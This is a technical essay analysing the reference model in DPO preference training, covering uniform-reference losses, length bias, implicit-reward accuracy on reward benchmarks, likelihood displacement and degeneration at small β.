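The DPO loss is still defined when the reference is uniform over responses of unlimited length, since it needs only the ratio of the reference probabilities of two responses. But the derivation has a gap, because the normaliser Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/β) is infinite unless the reward falls steeply enough with length. With a bounded reward there is no best policy, because the policy can always gain entropy by spreading its probability over longer responses. At β = 0.1 and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra random token adds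 0.1 · log 32,000 = 1.04 points to the objective. With a uniform reference, the theorem that every reward class contains an implicit reward also requires Z(x) to be finite.

A maximum length fixes this, and real training runs have one. But even then, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 99.997% of possible responses are as long as the limit allows. A model that sampled from this distribution would almost always write random tokens until it reached the limit.

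The other possibility is a model that gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V at every step. If one of these is the marker that ends the response, the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 without any limit on length. A response of |y| tokens, including that marker, has a log-probability of −|y| · log V, so the reference margin is −(|y_w| − |y_l|) · log V and the loss becomes

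L = −log σ( β( Δ_θ + (|y_w| − |y_l|) · log V ) )

This is the bare loss with a length penalty inside the sigmoid. The penalty has the same form as the one Park and colleagues add to DPO, with α = β log V. At β = 0.1 and V = 32,000, α is 1.04, about a hundred times the 0.01 in the earlier example. The reward objective still includes β times the policy's entropy, but it now also subtracts β log V for every token the policy writes.

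If the two responses in a pair have the same length, the extra term is zero and both versions give the same loss. For the pair with 60 and 20 tokens, they give opposite results. The table shows the gradient weight at the start of training, when the policy gives the longer response a log-probability of −90 and the shorter one −24. It covers both possible labels:

| Reference | Weight if the 60-token response is chosen | Weight if the 20-token response is chosen |
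|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform over responses | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |
| Uniform over tokens | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | almost exactly 1 |

With the SFT model as reference, a pair's starting weight doesn't depend on which response was chosen. With a reference that is uniform over responses, a pair starts with nearly full weight if the longer response was chosen and almost none if it was rejected. This is because raw log-probability is usually higher for shorter responses, so before any training the policy already ranks most pairs with a shorter chosen response correctly. The loss hardly trains on those pairs, and most of the gradient comes from pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

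Small differences in length are enough to cause this. At 1.2 nats per token and β = 0.1, a difference of 10 tokens gives a starting weight of 0.77 if the longer response is the chosen one and 0.23 if it is the rejected one. A policy could therefore learn to write longer responses even if labellers choose the longer and the shorter response equally often. Çağatan and Akgün expect severe length exploitation from raw log-likelihoods for the related reason that no reference cancels the part of the log-probability that comes from length. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the bare loss wrote responses about twice as long as the DPO model's.

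The token version has the opposite bias and is far more extreme. When the 20-token response is the chosen one, the weight stays near 1 until the policy's margin approaches 415 nats. If the short response's log-probability stayed at −24, the long one's would have to fall from −90 to −439 to reach that margin, or from −1.5 to −7.3 nats per token. Random tokens average −10.4 nats, so the loss would push the policy to make ordinary prose nearly as improbable as random tokens, only because it is in the longer response.

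A claim that a run used a "uniform reference" is therefore incomplete without the formula. The usual reference-free setting is uniform over responses, so it is likely to bias the model towards longer text.

### The entropy objective in online training

A policy trained on pairs from a fixed dataset cannot exploit the entropy term directly. Çağatan and Akgün tested what happens when it can, using reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and responses that the policy generates during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-4o mini to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

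They first had to change the objective, because a policy can raise its total entropy simply by writing more. They divided the log-probability by the response length, so the trainer maximised

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

This makes the entropy bonus much weaker than in the derivation. For responses of a given length, the bonus is at most β log V for the whole response, whereas the original term can add that much for every token.

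Even so, training was often unstable. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, all three models soon overoptimised with every entropy coefficient tried. They exploited the reward model, and their summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point, even at half that learning rate, though with a KL penalty it trained well at 10⁻⁶. The largest model behaved more like the smallest.

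The entropy bonus grew in the runs that overoptimised and shrank in the stable ones. This fits the three-response example, in which entropy does not protect against improbable text with a high reward. The bonus may not have caused the failures, since a policy drifting for other reasons would also become more random. The experiments used one task and a single run per setting, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may be chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that training on a fixed dataset provides some of the restraint that the reference otherwise would.

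### The objective that degenerated in the DPO paper

The DPO paper contains a well-known example of degeneration, and it is easy to read as a warning against dropping the reference. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a simpler baseline, which they call unlikelihood. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one:

L = −log π_θ(y_w|x) + α log π_θ(y_l|x)

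where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second term. On summarisation, this model repeated the word "when" over and over. The team left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, and blamed the unconstrained minimisation of the rejected response's likelihood.

With α = 1, the loss is just −Δ_θ. It has no reference model, but it also has no sigmoid, so every pair has a gradient weight of 1 at all times. The bare loss keeps the sigmoid:

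| Policy margin Δ_θ (nats) | Weight in the unweighted objective | Weight in the bare loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −66 | 1 | 0.9986 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.007 |

Suppose a step with full weight widens the margin by 1 nat, and the margin starts at 0. After 100 steps, the margin is 100 nats under the unweighted objective and about 22 under the bare loss, which would need about 220,000 steps to reach 100. Neither loss has a minimum at a finite margin, but under the bare loss the margin's growth slows greatly once the policy ranks a pair correctly.

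Adding a reference to the unweighted objective would not have helped. The loss would become −(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), and because Δ_ref is a constant, the gradient would stay the same. The repeated "when" is therefore evidence for using a declining weight, and Rafailov and colleagues present it that way too, describing the failed version as lacking the weighting coefficient.

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues cite the DPO paper for the claim that removing the reference can cause degeneration. In their own run without the reference, the model still scored above the SFT model, so removing it does not always cause degeneration.

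The experiment is still somewhat relevant to the bare loss. The two objectives give almost the same weight to a pair with a margin of −66 nats, and the weights stay close until the margin approaches zero. When the chosen response is much longer, the margin may stay in this range for most of a run under the bare loss. A very small β also weakens the protection, with or without a reference, because σ(−βΔ_θ) and σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) both stay near 0.5 until the margins become very large. All pairs then have nearly equal weight, as they do in the unweighted objective.

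### Does the uniform loss bound the DPO loss?

Xu and colleagues give a different justification for the bare loss. They call it an effective approximation of the DPO loss because it is an upper bound, so that lowering it also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. Their theorem is

L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U), with C = E[ β log π_w(y_l|x) ]

Here L(π_θ; U) is the DPO loss with a uniform reference U, and L(π_θ; π_w) is the same loss with the reference π_w, an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of the chosen responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has this policy and that it differs from the usual SFT reference.

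The proof does not need an ideal policy. For one pair, let R = (π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x))^β, and let p and q be the reference's probabilities for the chosen and rejected response, each raised to the power β. The bare loss is log(1 + R) and the DPO loss is log(1 + R · p/q). Adding log q, which is the constant C for this pair, to the DPO loss gives

log(q + R · p) ≤ log(1 + R)

The inequality holds whenever p and q are at most 1, which is true for any reference model. Xu and colleagues' proof sets p to 1 and then uses only the fact that q is at most 1. The theorem therefore holds for every reference, even a very bad one, so it can't show that a uniform reference is a particularly good substitute for π_w.

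Taken literally, the special case is not well defined. If π_w gives the chosen response a probability of 1, it must give the rejected response a probability of 0. The DPO loss is then infinite and C is minus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

With an ordinary reference, the bound is valid but usually too loose to be informative. For the pair with 60 and 20 tokens at β = 0.1, these are the losses before any training:

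| | DPO loss, SFT reference | Bare loss | Upper bound on the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-token response chosen | 0.693 | 6.601 | 9.001 |
| 20-token response chosen | 0.693 | 0.001 | 9.001 |

The upper bound is the bare loss minus C, where C is 0.1 times the reference's log-probability for the rejected response. C is −2.4 in the upper row and −9 in the lower row. In the lower row, the policy has learned nothing and the DPO loss is at its starting value, yet the bare loss is almost zero, so minimising it would barely train the policy on this pair. Longer responses loosen the bound further. A rejected response of 300 tokens, at −1.2 nats per token, adds 36 to it. The bound is tight only if the reference's probabilities for both responses are near 1 when raised to the power β, which is possible for one-word answers. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two such answers,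 the slack is only 0.07.

A more useful comparison follows from the shape of the loss. The slope of −log σ(u) is always between −1 and 0, so shifting u by some amount changes the loss by no more than that amount. Since the two losses differ only by a shift of βΔ_ref,

| L(π_θ; π_ref) − L(π_θ; U) | ≤ β · |Δ_ref|

for each pair, where the outer bars also mark an absolute value. This limits the difference in both directions. For the example pair it is 6.6 at β = 0.1, so the losses can be far apart, and they are. At β = 0.01 the limit is 0.66, and the bare loss gives the pair a starting weight of 0.66 when the longer response is the chosen one, fairly close to DPO's 0.5. The uniform reference is a good approximation when β times the reference margin is small for most pairs.

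*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) calls CPO's removal of the reference an ad hoc modification of DPO. It keeps the reference in its own variant because computing the reference probabilities before training adds negligible overhead. "Ad hoc" is fair if the upper bound is the only justification, but the loss without a reference also follows exactly from the maximum-entropy objective. Translation may also be a favourable case for dropping the reference, because two translations of the same sentence are probably closer in length and reference probability than two answers to an open question.

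## Scoring responses with a trained model, with and without the reference

A DPO-trained model can both write responses and compare them. Its implicit reward scores each response, and the one with the higher score is preferred. Leaving the reference out of this score is the easiest way to test what it contributes, because the model doesn't need retraining. The same model scores the same pairs with and without the reference, so any difference in accuracy comes from the reference.

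### What the subtraction removes

The judge ranks a pair correctly when Δ_θ > Δ_ref if it uses the reference, and when Δ_θ > 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying both scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged. The two rules disagree only when the policy margin lies between zero and the reference margin. In the earlier example pair, the policy margin was −59 nats and the reference margin was −66, so the judge ranks the pair correctly only with the reference.

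The policy margin is the sum of two parts:

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)

The implicit reward uses only the bracketed term, so it subtracts Δ_ref. This helps when Δ_ref is mostly irrelevant to quality, because it removes noise, but it loses information when the untrained model already tended to prefer the better response.

For open-ended questions, much of Δ_ref comes from length and wording, as in the example pair, so a judge without the reference scores short responses and common phrases higher. Suppose the model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.4 and "myocardial infarction" a probability of 0.02 at the same point in an answer. The answer that uses "myocardial infarction" scores ln 20 = 3.0 nats lower, whichever term the reader prefers. Training changed the difference between the two responses in the example pair by only 7 nats, so three such phrases, totalling 9 nats, could hide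 its effect.

### Accuracy on ready-made pairs

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives about 50%. The team tested 14 DPO models with and without a reference, using four categories. Chat Hard contains trick questions and subtly wrong answers. Safety tests whether the model scores refusals higher when a request is dangerous, and helpful answers higher when a request only looks dangerous. Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions.

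All 14 models became less accurate without the reference, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. The table shows five of them, with the means over all 14 calculated from the published figures. The last four columns give the change in points when the reference is removed:

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
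| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Mean of all 14 | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

Length is probably not the main cause of the losses. Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better response is about as long as the worse one or shorter, which should help a scoring method that favours short text. In Safety, a refusal is the right answer in 490 of 740 pairs. If refusals are usually shorter, always choosing the shorter response would score about 66%. The Nous Hermes model scores 82.3% on Safety in the benchmark's main results, so a loss of 48.7 points would leave it near 34%, well below chance. Wording is a more likely explanation,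 though the experiment did not separate the effect of wording from that of length.

Reasoning is the exception, with 11 of the 14 models improving without the reference. Many of its code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so the effects of length and style nearly cancel even without the reference. The rest of Δ_ref may be useful, because a model trained on a lot of working code tends to assign low probability to bugs.

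The three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on Chat when the reference was removed. Their developers did not document which reference they used in training, so the benchmark may have used a different one. Lambert and colleagues found that using a similar but wrong base model lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing. For instance, training improved the margin in the example pair by 7 nats. If a different reference gave each token of the 60-token response a log-probability 0.15 nats higher, and left the short response unchanged, that improvement would fall from 7 nats to −2. A wrong reference can't fully explain the Qwen results, however, because these models were among the more accurate on Chat Hard with the same reference.

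A second benchmark makes the comparison with more closely matched models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used GPT-4o to write most of the better and worse responses, and introduced small factual errors into the worse chat answers. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed one and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. The team took four DPO models trained from Tulu 2 13B on different preference datasets and compared them with sequence classifiers, which are dedicated reward models that output a single number, trained on the same datasets:

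| Preference dataset | DPO without reference | DPO with reference | Sequence classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

Using the reference added between 6.3 and 14.2 points, enough to take every DPO model from doing worse than the classifier trained on the same data to doing better.

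A judge that favours short text is at a particular disadvantage on RM-Bench. The benchmark pairs every style of better response with every style of worse response, so the styles differ in six of the nine combinations. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones 350 or more. When two styles are paired, each is the better response half the time, so a judge that always chose the shorter response would score 50% on those six combinations, whatever the content. This may explain why the scores without a reference are so close to chance, but not why two of them are below it.

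The ablation shows that the implicit reward needs its reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference also explains why the DPO models beat the classifiers, but the ablation can't establish this because a classifier has no reference to remove.

### Choosing the best of several solutions

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the contrary result in mathematics. It uses the implicit reward as a process reward, which scores each step of a solution separately. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a step's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens.

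They sampled eight solutions to each training problem from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the same model on them with DPO. For the test, a generator wrote up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The judge gave every solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and picked the solution with the highest score. The team removed the reference from training, from scoring or from both. These are the percentages of problems solved with 64 candidates, under three different generators:

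| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no judge | – | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Judge without DPO training | No | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Yes | No | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | Yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | No | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

Removing the reference did not consistently lower accuracy. Averaged over all three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates, accuracy was 50.4% with the reference in both places and 50.3% with it in neither. With 500 problems, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about two percentage points, so most of the differences between the last four rows could be due to chance.

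Omitting the reference also saves computing time. In the team's measurements, scoring with the reference increased the total time by about 50% when the generator was Mistral 7B, but by only 10% when it was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because generating the solutions then took most of the time.

### What could reconcile the results

Yuan and colleagues tried several losses elsewhere in the paper, but they used DPO in this experiment, so a different training loss doesn't explain the result. The row that used the reference in training but not in scoring reports the same test that the two benchmarks ran, and here the judge passed it.

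Their explanation is that the reference was already useful for ranking solutions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had been through preference training at Meta, and choosing solutions by its raw log-probabilities worked better than choosing at random even before the team trained it further. A good step may have a high probability under both models, in which case dividing one probability by the other lowers its score. In terms of margins, subtracting Δ_ref discarded useful information.

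This fits the table, but a strong model doesn't guarantee accurate scoring on other kinds of text. Without a reference, Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 64.1% on RewardBench, below the 66.8% of the smaller Qwen1.5 7B Chat. The 14 models scored between 70% and 82% with a reference, but none exceeded 67% without one.

The source of the candidates may matter too. In the mathematics test, one generator writes all the solutions to a problem, so they probably resemble one another in style and length. RewardBench often pairs responses from different models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. RM-Bench takes both responses from GPT-4o in most of its domains, but the reference still helped there, so sharing a generator probably doesn't remove the reference's benefit if the responses have deliberately different styles.

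Scoring by the lowest step also weakens the effect of length. Suppose every step of a solution has a log-probability of −10 nats. A solution with 10 steps totals −100 and one with 20 steps totals −200, but the lowest step is −10 in both. Length still has some effect, because long steps have lower scores than short ones and a longer solution has more chances to contain a bad step.

The subject matter seems the best explanation. Removing the reference also did little or no harm in RewardBench's Reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code, even though the models, pairs and scores differed from those in the process-reward experiment. An improbable step in mathematics or code is often a mistake, whereas an improbable phrase in a chat answer may just be a less common way to say something true. This is an inference, because none of the three experiments varied the subject, the source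 of the candidates and the scoring rule one at a time. A direct test would score one trained model's chat answers and mathematics solutions with and without the reference.

### Implicit rewards against dedicated reward models

Even with the right reference, DPO models are usually not the most accurate models for scoring responses. In the 2024 RewardBench results, the leading classifier scored 89.0%, while Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 76.1%. On older collections of human preferences, that DPO model scored 52.8%, and most of the leading classifiers scored over 70%. In the overall RM-Bench ranking, the best dedicated reward model scored 70.1%, and the highest-ranked DPO model came fourteenth with 64.8%. These rankings are useful for choosing a model to score responses, but the models had different training data, so the rankings don't show whether the implicit reward causes the DPO models' lower scores.

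Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of judge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and loss. The implicit judges usually did worse on new responses from the same dataset, and worse again when the team paraphrased or translated the responses. The implicit judges did as well as the explicit judges or better on mathematics and code, which were outside the training domain.

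Razin and colleagues reject the explanation that implicit judges lag because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained judges to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit judge was right on 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it couldn't generate a single correct cycle. In the process-reward experiments, DPO training similarly made Llama 3.1 8B a better judge of mathematics while its accuracy at solving the problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

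The reference is part of the reason a model can judge responses well without being likely to write correct ones. A model that scores responses by the log-ratio can give a high score to a correct response whose probability has risen from one in a billion to one in a million, even though it is still very unlikely to write that response. Without a reference, a perfect judge would have to give every correct response a higher probability than any incorrect one, so its most probable response would have to be correct.

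According to their analysis, implicit judges are limited because training ties the reward to particular tokens. Raising the probability of one sentence may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two sentences that share a meaning but few words. Subtracting the reference can't fix the implicit judge's dependence on particular tokens, because it only removes preferences the model had before training.

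More recent evaluations are less favourable to implicit rewards than RM-Bench was. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 judges on matching responses to users' differing tastes, such as a preference for technical or casual explanations. Each prompt came with four responses, one of which suited it. The DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, scored with its reference, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 62.7% for the dedicated reward model built on the same backbone and 70.0% for the best judge. It picked the right response out of four 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the dedicated Tulu model and 25% for guessing.

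Individual DPO models can still be robust. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidence 26 judges lost on RM-Bench's chat pairs after changes such as adding typing errors to the prompt, or translating the responses, lengthening them or replacing words with synonyms. Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant loss under any of the ten changes, while most dedicated models lost confidence when the responses were translated. SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, the other DPO model, had the largest losses of all 26 when the responses became longer or gained Markdown formatting. Two models are too few to characterise DPO judges in general. A judge with steady confidence can also be inaccurate, and the Tulu model was right 63.8% of the time on RM-Bench as a whole.

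## How far the reference protects language ability

Many developers keep the reference because they expect the model to deteriorate without it. Liu and colleagues, in their DPO survey, credit a static reference with stable training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, warns that removing or weakening the KL penalty leads to degenerate solutions. The theorem behind this warning concerns an objective with no KL penalty at all, whose best policy always gives the single response with the highest reward. That policy loses variety, not language ability. The theorem also doesn't cover a uniform reference, which leaves an entropy bonus in the objective.

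Training results don't fit well with the claim that the reference protects language ability. Several models have degenerated with the reference, and one 7-billion-parameter model improved without it.

### What the loss leaves free

RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses the policy has just generated. Suppose the policy starts producing a garbled response with probability 0.1, while the reference gives it a log-probability of −200. At β = 0.1, the penalty for each such response is 0.1 · (−2.3 + 200) ≈ 19.8 reward points, which would outweigh almost any reward. DPO on fixed pairs has no such check, because the probability of a garbled response doesn't appear in the loss unless that response is in the training data.

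For responses that are in the data, both log-probabilities in a pair can still fall together without changing the loss, whatever the reference.

The reference also doesn't limit the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses if each pair has one fixed label. Azar and others made this argument in 2023, when they introduced a related loss called IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a unanimous preference only if the chosen response's reward is infinitely higher. The optimal margin, Δ* = Δ_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β, is then infinite too, whatever Δ_ref and β are. DPO and the bare loss therefore both push the policy towards giving the rejected response zero probability. Liu and colleagues, in their study of reference policies, describe IPO as a response to DPO's tendency to overfit despite the KL penalty.

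IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, (Δ_θ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's margin is 5 nats above the reference's, and it rises beyond that. The reference therefore determines the margin at which IPO training ends, while in DPO it affects only how fast the margin grows.

The effect on speed can be large. Take the pair with a 60-token and a 20-token response, where the SFT model gives the longer one a log-probability 66 nats lower. Suppose again that a step with full weight widens the margin by 1 nat, and that the trainer uses only this pair. After 1,000 steps at β = 0.1, the margin has grown by these amounts:

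| Reference | 60-token response chosen | 20-token response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 46 nats | 46 nats |
| Uniform over responses | 111 nats | 1.3 nats |

Without the SFT reference, the policy moves much further on one kind of pair and hardly at all on the other. The average over the two labels rises only from 46 to 56 nats. Training slows under both losses as the margin grows, but it starts to slow near a margin of zero with the bare loss and near the reference's margin with DPO. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) notes that the reference matters little, and could easily be left out, when it gives both responses similar probabilities.

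### Likelihood displacement

The probability of the chosen responses often falls during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a decrease in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also decreases.

They produced it with very simple data. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they used DPO to train each model on just one prompt. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

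The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. It multiplies a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by an output vector for each token. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose these output vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 2) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), so whatever the two words have in common cancels. A step in this direction raises the logit of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If these are the only three tokens, the probabilities change as follows:

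| | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.0015 | 0.00001 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.371 |

The loss falls at every step, but most of the probability goes to the opposite of the chosen answer.

The reference plays no part in this mechanism. For a single pair, it changes only the size of the step, so the bare loss moves the hidden vector in the same direction as DPO does. IPO also moves it in that direction, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO.

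For longer responses, they predict displacement with a score based on how similar the model's hidden vectors are for the two responses. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses scored by GPT-4. In subsets of 512 pairs, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more where the score was higher, and rose where the score was lowest.

In pairs with high similarity scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. When the rejected response is longer, the bare loss gives the pair almost no weight at first, because the policy already assigns a higher probability to the shorter, chosen response. Removing the reference might therefore reduce displacement from these pairs. This is an inference from the two results, and the paper did not test it.

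Displacement can do damage even with the reference in place. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the models wrote themselves. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of some refusals in favour of others, and the models complied more often. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. The models refused less often but kept their ability to write. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training.

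Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, followed displacement over a longer run in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, eight of which appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more probable, then declined together with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The paper attributes the decline to the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. However, a real network adjusts logits, and the DPO gradient with respect to each logit is bounded, so the unbounded gradient is partly a result of differentiating with respect to probabilities. The finding that probability can move to unseen responses doesn't depend on the gradient being unbounded.

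### What limits the drift in practice

Most DPO models still write well, despite how much the loss allows, because the policy starts as a copy of a competent model and training changes it only a little. The size of that change depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, as well as on the reference's influence on the gradient weights. *SynPO* (2025), which applies preference training to video captioning, reports that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses fell together under DPO, particularly at higher learning rates.

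Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, show how much the length of training matters. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.95:

| Training | Correct answers | Confident errors |
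|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 1,615 |
| DPO, 1 epoch | 47.1% | 1,641 |
| DPO, 10 epochs | 42.9% | 2,138 |
| DPO with a capped margin, 10 epochs | 47.6% | 1,481 |

One epoch did little harm, but ten epochs lowered accuracy by almost five points, even though the loss included the reference throughout. In the last run, a pair stopped contributing to the gradient once β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) reached a ceiling, and accuracy barely changed. The reference alone did not protect the model's knowledge, but stopping early or capping the margin did.

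Huang and colleagues suggest a reason the reference helps little with obscure facts. If the SFT model hasn't learned an answer, it gives the candidates similar probabilities, so Δ_ref is close to zero and the DPO loss is close to the bare loss. This explanation applies mainly to short answers of similar length.

*Antislop* (2025) describes a training method that reduces overused phrases in a model's writing by comparing the logits of chosen and rejected tokens. The method has two kinds of protection. It stops training on a comparison once the chosen token leads by a set amount, and it penalises the squared distance between the policy's logits and the reference's. Effectively disabling the stopping rule in a 12-billion-parameter model made it repeat single words. Removing the penalty lowered writing quality by 71% on the paper's own rubric.

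Both DPO and the bare loss have a gentler version of the first part, because their gradient weight falls as the margin grows. Neither has an equivalent of the second part. In *Antislop*, the reference protected the writing through an explicit penalty, so the result is not evidence that DPO's constant offset also protects it. Strengthening the penalty also lowered preference accuracy, from 95% at the default strength to 74% at eight times the default.

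*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) credits a substantial KL coefficient with preventing collapse in a model that works with images. A larger β could help in DPO simply because each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks sooner. This would be the first kind of protection, which does not need the SFT model as the reference.

### Weakening the reference through β

Liu and colleagues' study of reference policies is the closest test of the common claim. Liu and colleagues used two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for up to three epochs, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and chose one by its loss on held-out pairs. This early stopping gave every run some protection.

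For the main evaluation they used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for the judge's preference for long responses. The table also gives the policy's ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability:

| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranking accuracy |
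|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Lowering β from the usual 0.1 at first helped both Tulu 2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Tulu 2 then fell below its starting point at β = 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005, while the Qwen2 model degenerated at 0.001. These runs used the SFT model as the reference. When an unrelated model replaced it, Tulu 2 degenerated even at β = 0.1. Including a reference in the loss is therefore not enough to prevent degeneration.

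This happens because the gradient weight shrinks more slowly when β is small. At β = 0.005, the weight falls to 0.12 only when the policy's margin is 400 nats above the reference's, compared with 20 nats at β = 0.1. The pairs therefore continue to change the policy long after it has learned the preference.

Ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of quality here. Both models ranked pairs best at β = 0.005, where one had lost almost four points and the other no longer worked. Implicit reward accuracy was also a poor indicator, since the Mistral model's was highest, at 76.6%, at the same β.

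Huang and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern on factual questions. After one epoch of training, accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 46.8% at β = 0.05, 47.2% at 0.1 and 47.4% at 0.2. Each setting was run only once, so these small differences could be due to chance, although confident errors also fell steadily as β rose.

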